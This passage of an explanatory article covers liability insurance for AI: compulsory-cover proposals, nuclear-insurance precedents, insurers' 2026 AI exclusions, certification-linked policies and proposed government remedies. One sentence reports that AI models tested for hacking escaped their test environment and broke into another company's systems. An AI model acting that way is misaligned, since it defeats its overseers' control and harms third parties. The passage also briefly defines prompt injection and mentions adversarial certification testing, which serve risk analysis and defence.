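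Insurers also struggle to judge how careful a company is. Few employ people who can audit an AI system, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect customers to prefer insurers that ask fewer questions. Trout accepts that premiums may have to be crude but argues, as he does about cyber insurance, that they would still restrain activity. He thinks this matters especially for AI because competition pushes companies to deploy too much too quickly.

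How much a crude premium would restrain AI companies depends on its size. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year to cover AI catastrophes. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is a small sum for a large company competing in what Trout thinks could become a multitrillion-dollar market.

There is also little agreement on which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Trout answers that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some requirements. AI insurers could likewise refuse to cover a company that lacked certain protections against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. But cyber insurers had more than two decades to learn, and AI systems change quickly.

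Finally, many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer cannot spread that risk by pooling more customers who use the same model. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond by avoiding large policies. Trout agrees that pooling works badly here, but sees an opportunity, because an insurer that cannot rely on pooling has to control its losses by studying the danger and making policyholders safer.

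Trout's review of past catastrophes gives this some support. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. But before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. He concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought about, even very uncertain ones, but not dangers they have overlooked. However, pricing a danger well enough to stay solvent is easier than reducing it, and insurers can also stay solvent by limiting what they cover.

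Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI risks and incidents. They approve of California's 2025 law, which requires this, although it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Trout wants such reporting too, so the disagreement is over whether governments should also intervene in the insurance market.

### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

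The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) considered a European Parliament proposal to require operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance. They concluded that a mandate makes sense only where an activity may cause serious damage and lead to insolvency.

That argument is weak for the largest AI companies. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so any could pay the $20 billion that insurers might cover. He relies mainly on other distortions. Companies are racing for market share, and each benefits from safety research that its competitors pay for. A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all. The company most eager to race ahead may also underestimate the danger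 most.

Insurance could correct a company's overconfidence. Suppose a company thinks it has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, but the true chance is 1 percent. A $5 million precaution would halve the risk. The company expects to save only $1 million a year from the precaution, so it does not buy it. An insurer that knew the true chance would cut the premium by $10 million if the company took the precaution, so the company would take it. Insurance would then have a net regulatory effect even though the company could pay for the disaster itself. This requires the insurer to estimate the risk better than the company does and to be able to check that the precaution is in place.

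Trout's plan is to create such an insurer by requiring only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He warns against a broad mandate that makes many businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them and would spread their attention over many small risks.

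The law would also bar pure captives, insurers that cover only the firm that owns them. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the mandate through its own captive while keeping the risk within the same corporate group. The captive would have little independence to challenge its owner's optimism and no way to make competitors cooperate on safety.

Ordinary insurers would probably not supply the required cover. From his conversations with them, Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage AI developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurers offer the cover through a joint underwriting association, which spreads the risk among them. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and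 Dattani, September 2026) renewed the proposal, with a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research.

A mutual with five equal members would pass about $400 million of a $2 billion loss to each of them, so every member would have a strong reason to watch the others. But the members would also share the overconfidence that the mutual is supposed to correct, and all of them would want low premiums. Trout proposes to guard against this by requiring a high financial-strength rating from an outside agency. An article in Lawfare proposes to make AI companies monitor each other without an insurer, by making the leading companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for.

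The last part of the plan is strict, or no-fault, liability. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry might therefore prefer low safety standards, because higher standards at one company would make its other policyholders look careless. If developers had to pay regardless of fault, the insurer could not save money this way. Trout (2024) also proposes, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, to make the developer the only liable party and cap what it owes.

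Trout and Weil disagree about the limit. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because the prospect of even larger losses would not make developers much more careful. Weil objects that a limit makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout models much of his plan on nuclear power insurance. American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to buy private insurance, directed claims to them, limited their liability and backed the private insurance with government cover. Insurers formed the pool now called American Nuclear Insurers to provide the private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute. Reddy observes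 that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety.

The pool's engineers inspect plants and add surcharges for weaknesses they find. Their ratings correlate with the findings of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the surcharges seem to reflect real differences in safety. The industry also has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, but it mainly covers operators' own losses, so it is a better precedent for shared first-party insurance than for the liability mutual that Trout wants.

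His most striking evidence is a 1981 study that inferred the rate of serious reactor accidents from insurers' premiums. The premiums implied about one accident per 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. A 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years at the insurers' rate and every 200 years at the government's. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

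This comparison makes the insurers look somewhat better than it should. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, after the government report but before the study of premiums. Insurers may also charge extra for uncertainty, which would make the accident rate implied by their premiums higher than the rate they expect. And accurate premiums don't show that insurers made reactors safer. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten and gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors and the industry's own safety body were also working on safety at the same plants.

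AI differs from nuclear power in several ways. An insurer can visit every reactor, but a developer can run copies of one AI model in many data centres for millions of users. If the developer publishes the model, other people can alter it and run it themselves. Trout's narrow mandate partly addresses this difficulty by focusing on a few developers, but the safety of their models still depends partly on what users do.

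Nuclear insurers also work alongside a public inspector that can shut a plant down. Trout admits that private regulation of AI could discourage governments from building their own expertise. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so lessons from one inspection remain useful, whereas an AI developer can replace its model within months. Cheap testing makes up for some of this difference, but only if the insurer repeats the tests whenever the system changes.

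The government's role in nuclear insurance is another point of dispute. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. It cites a sketch by AIUC and others in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would add tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. If the government paid earlier, the industry would have less reason to prevent accidents. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies.

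### Harms that insurance cannot pay for

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reports his further calls for state-funded research, more openness from developers and stronger incentives to take the risks seriously.

Compulsory liability insurance could pay for damage from a large cyberattack or compensate people injured by a power grid failure. It could not pay out after human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money, or after a disaster that destroyed the courts and the financial system. It would also fail to cover some lesser harms. Weil notes that if AI-generated misinformation distorts an election, no individual voter has the right to sue, so a liability insurer would never receive a claim.

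More capital would allow insurance to cover some larger disasters. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. He concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. For such risks, the premium would be a tax, which could discourage dangerous development and fund safety research.

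Trout also hopes that insurers' efforts to prevent smaller disasters would make extinction less likely. That would work if the same precautions prevented both. Better security against thieves, for example, might prevent both, but it would not stop a developer from building a system that nobody could control.

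## What insurers are doing about AI in 2026

Insurers have so far prepared to exclude AI much more widely than they have offered to cover it. Most American general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage, use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes harm from a firm's products and finished work.

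According to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*, the broadest form applies to any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) object in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this groups programs that only write text with agents that carry out plans with little supervision.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to go further and exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an allegation alone could trigger the exclusion. Suppose a customer slips in a shop, and the lawsuit mentions that the shop used AI to schedule its cleaners. The shop could lose its cover even if the software had nothing to do with the fall.

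More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. CSIS cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. An approved exclusion affects a customer only once the insurer adds it to that customer's policy. AIG filed one but has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may discourage some insurers from using them, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

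More exclusions are likely. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An executive at the cyber underwriter Resilience said many insurers had since "tapped their brakes" (Claims Journal, *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply*, 2026). Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, expects insurers to combine exclusions with separate AI policies priced according to risk (Hemenway, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, 2026).

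### Silent coverage

A policy that neither names nor excludes AI may still cover the harm it causes, which is called silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. However, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that silent wording could leave claims in dispute. Policyholders can lose such disputes. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

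Silent coverage also weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer that does not ask about a customer's AI cannot charge less for using it safely. Suppose a firm's AI system leads to an average of $200,000 in successful claims a year, and $50,000 of safeguards would halve that amount. Under silent coverage, the firm pays the same premium with or without the safeguards, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

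If the insurer excludes AI, the firm has to pay AI claims itself. The safeguards now save it $100,000, so it buys them. A firm that can pay for the harm it causes may be more careful under an exclusion than under silent coverage. But the exclusion only restores the incentive that liability gives an uninsured firm, so it has no net regulatory effect.

A general exclusion also doesn't reward precautions, because the insurer refuses to cover careful and careless users alike. It gives the insurer little reason to learn which safeguards work. A narrower exclusion could encourage a specific precaution. If a policy excluded only AI agents that move money without human approval, a firm could keep its cover by adding an approval step.

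General exclusions are worst where the firm is judgment-proof, because its victims may have nobody to collect from. Other firms may stop using AI, which reduces harm only if whatever they use instead is safer. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

### Policies that cover AI

A few insurers cover AI explicitly, and some examine the system first. Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an accuracy rate, and the policy pays if the system falls short. One such policy covers a mortgage-screening AI tool that Munich Re evaluated itself.

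Munich Re loses money if it overestimates a system, so it has good reason to test carefully. But the policy encourages only the performance that the target measures. A mortgage tool could meet a target for overall accuracy while making most of its mistakes about one group of applicants.

Armilla arranges cover of up to $25 million, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses including those from AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and breaches of regulations. In a white paper on AI litigation, Armilla says it prices a system's risk by examining its design, training data, operational controls and intended use, the kind of information an insurer needs to charge careful customers less.

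AIUC, Trout's employer, links cover to safety most explicitly. It offers up to $50 million in cover and requires customers to be certified under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. According to a summary on the website Plushcap, the standard has 51 requirements. A company first finds and fixes gaps, then undergoes technical tests and an independent audit. The tests recur every quarter and the audit every year.

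AIUC-1 is also unusually specific. To reduce hallucinations, it prescribes citations that users can see and filters that check answers against source material. NIST, the American standards agency, only recommends such safeguards in its voluntary framework. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC. They also note that AIUC-1 sets no controls for the developers of the underlying models, a limit that matters for Trout's larger plan.

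ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other adversarial tests. Such testing is much closer to inspection than the questionnaires that cyber insurers long relied on are.

It is harder to establish whether companies with safer AI systems pay lower premiums. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that its prices would reflect how safe a system was. A year later, Trout and colleagues were still recommending that AI insurers give discounts for better safeguards, as cyber insurers sometimes do. Neither source shows what customers pay. Requiring a certificate for cover can encourage safety even without a discount, but it gives a company that already has one no reason to do more.

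Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that smaller AI companies need insurance to win contracts with large businesses, so they have to adopt the safeguards insurers require. Companies would add these safeguards while fixing gaps before the AIUC-1 audit. But certification alone does not show that a company added any safeguards to get insurance. A company selling voice agents to large businesses already has good reasons to secure them, and companies that expect to pass easily are the most likely to apply first. Better evidence would be a list of safeguards that companies added to get cover, followed by fewer incidents than at similar companies without cover.

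### How much the policies cover

AI companies' legal liabilities can far exceed the limits of these policies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. It was five times OpenAI's reported cover and 30 times AIUC's maximum. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has acknowledged that the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the leading developers.

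The settlement shows how large the sums can be, but it is weaker evidence of a gap in safety insurance. The lawsuit was about how Anthropic obtained and used books, which the company could largely control, and Shavell's argument about exclusions suggests that such choices are poorly suited to insurance. The low limits matter more for accidents. If a developer with $50 million of cover has a $1 billion accident, its insurer loses no more than it would in a $50 million accident, so the insurer has little reason to care how far losses exceed the limit.

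Another problem is that developers' contracts can limit how much their customers recover. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A business that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $100,000, unless an exception applied. OpenAI and several competitors make an exception for intellectual property claims. The cap does not bind injured third parties, who never signed the contract and may still sue the developer.

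Insurers may not cover the rest of that business's loss either. Trout and colleagues recommend that they exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers. The concern is reasonable, since three developers account for more than 80 percent of business use. But Ben-Shahar and Logue wanted the law to place product risks with manufacturers' insurers because those insurers could do the most to reduce them. These contracts and exclusions instead leave the loss with a business that cannot repair the model.

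### Why insurers hesitate

Large buyers want AI insurance. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover designed for AI, and over two thirds were willing to pay at least 10 percent more for it.

In 2025 the association also assessed generative AI against nine long-standing criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. According to CSIS's summary, AI failed three criteria and had significant difficulty with five. It failed on maximum possible loss, again because a single defect could lead to so many claims, and on information asymmetry, because insurers cannot easily see how customers use AI. CSIS identifies the third as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another.

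CSIS cites four cases to show how much losses vary, from 812 Canadian dollars for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. It attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. But one was a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes, and Anthropic's case was about copying books. An insurer would put these cases in separate categories, and losses within each category may be more predictable than the full range suggests, though insurers need enough cases to find out.

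The Geneva Association's report also includes a chart, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance. It marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk and wouldn't expect its cyber policy, for example, to cover bodily injury.

Insurers may also overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey believed that their policyholders managed it adequately, but in a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, but the contrast gives insurers a reason to check customers' practices instead of relying on their assurances.

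Lior (2025), in *E/Insuring the AI Age*, interviewed underwriters, brokers and businesses that use AI about whether AI needs its own policies, whether existing policies leave dangerous gaps, and what legislators should do. Her interviewees closely linked the growth of AI insurance to expected regulation and large financial penalties. This fits poorly with the hope that insurers will regulate AI where governments do not. If businesses buy cover mainly because they expect new laws, weak regulation will also mean a weak insurance market. However, these findings reflect what people in the market expect, and Madhok and Lior (2026), in *AI liability in practice*, describe much of that market as still unsettled.

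### What insurers can learn from past losses

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright claims feature prominently, while businesses that only use AI barely appear. This may be because they rarely cause serious harm, or because few people report it. An insurer pricing coverage for an AI customer-service agent learns little from a copyright lawsuit against the company that trained the model.

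Other counts look quite different, so even the basic pattern of losses seems to depend on which cases researchers include. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo that found more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Only 11.2 percent of them were copyright claims.

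Court records also miss many kinds of harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with U.S. federal court opinions. Two categories, one for system failures and the other for large-scale disinformation and surveillance, made up about 35 percent of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Some of these incidents may have been settled or gone to state court, but liability insurers have little reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim.

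Trout and colleagues propose to use tests where loss records are missing. Their pricing method starts from a simple estimate:

expected yearly loss ≈ amount of use × chance of a harmful failure per use × cost of each failure

Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, fails harmfully in one of every 100,000, and causes $5,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If tests show that a new filter halves the failure rate, the insurer can cut the annual premium by about $25,000. It would then adjust the premium to reflect the industry, the system's safeguards and the risk of many claims at once.

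This method would reward particular precautions and reflect changes to a model much sooner than past claims could. But it depends on the tests resembling real use, and it is better suited to common mistakes than to deliberate attacks.

### Proposed remedies

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that governments could help this market develop years sooner, and proposes four measures.

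To address the shortage of loss data, it proposes that NIST run an incident database. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots report near misses. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. This measure has the broadest support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff.

CSIS proposes a working group of state and federal officials to address silent coverage and overly broad exclusions. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began imposing a similar requirement for cyber risks in 2019. Clearer policies would let customers see where they lack coverage, but some insurers would probably respond by excluding AI.

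Licensed verifiers would address information asymmetry by checking AI systems for insurers and others. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027, and its courts may consider their findings as evidence. The nonprofit Fathom, which devised the idea, sponsored the CSIS report.

An Ohio bill would go further than Connecticut's law by having courts presume that a company was not liable for the kinds of harm a verifier had checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a known danger. This could make AI easier to insure but less safe. If the verifier's standard was weak, victims would lose claims they might otherwise have won, and the company and its insurer would have less reason to prevent the harm.

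The last proposal, a federal backstop like the one in nuclear insurance, addresses the maximum possible loss. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which AI disasters would qualify. It cites a dispute of about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The two sides settled in 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.
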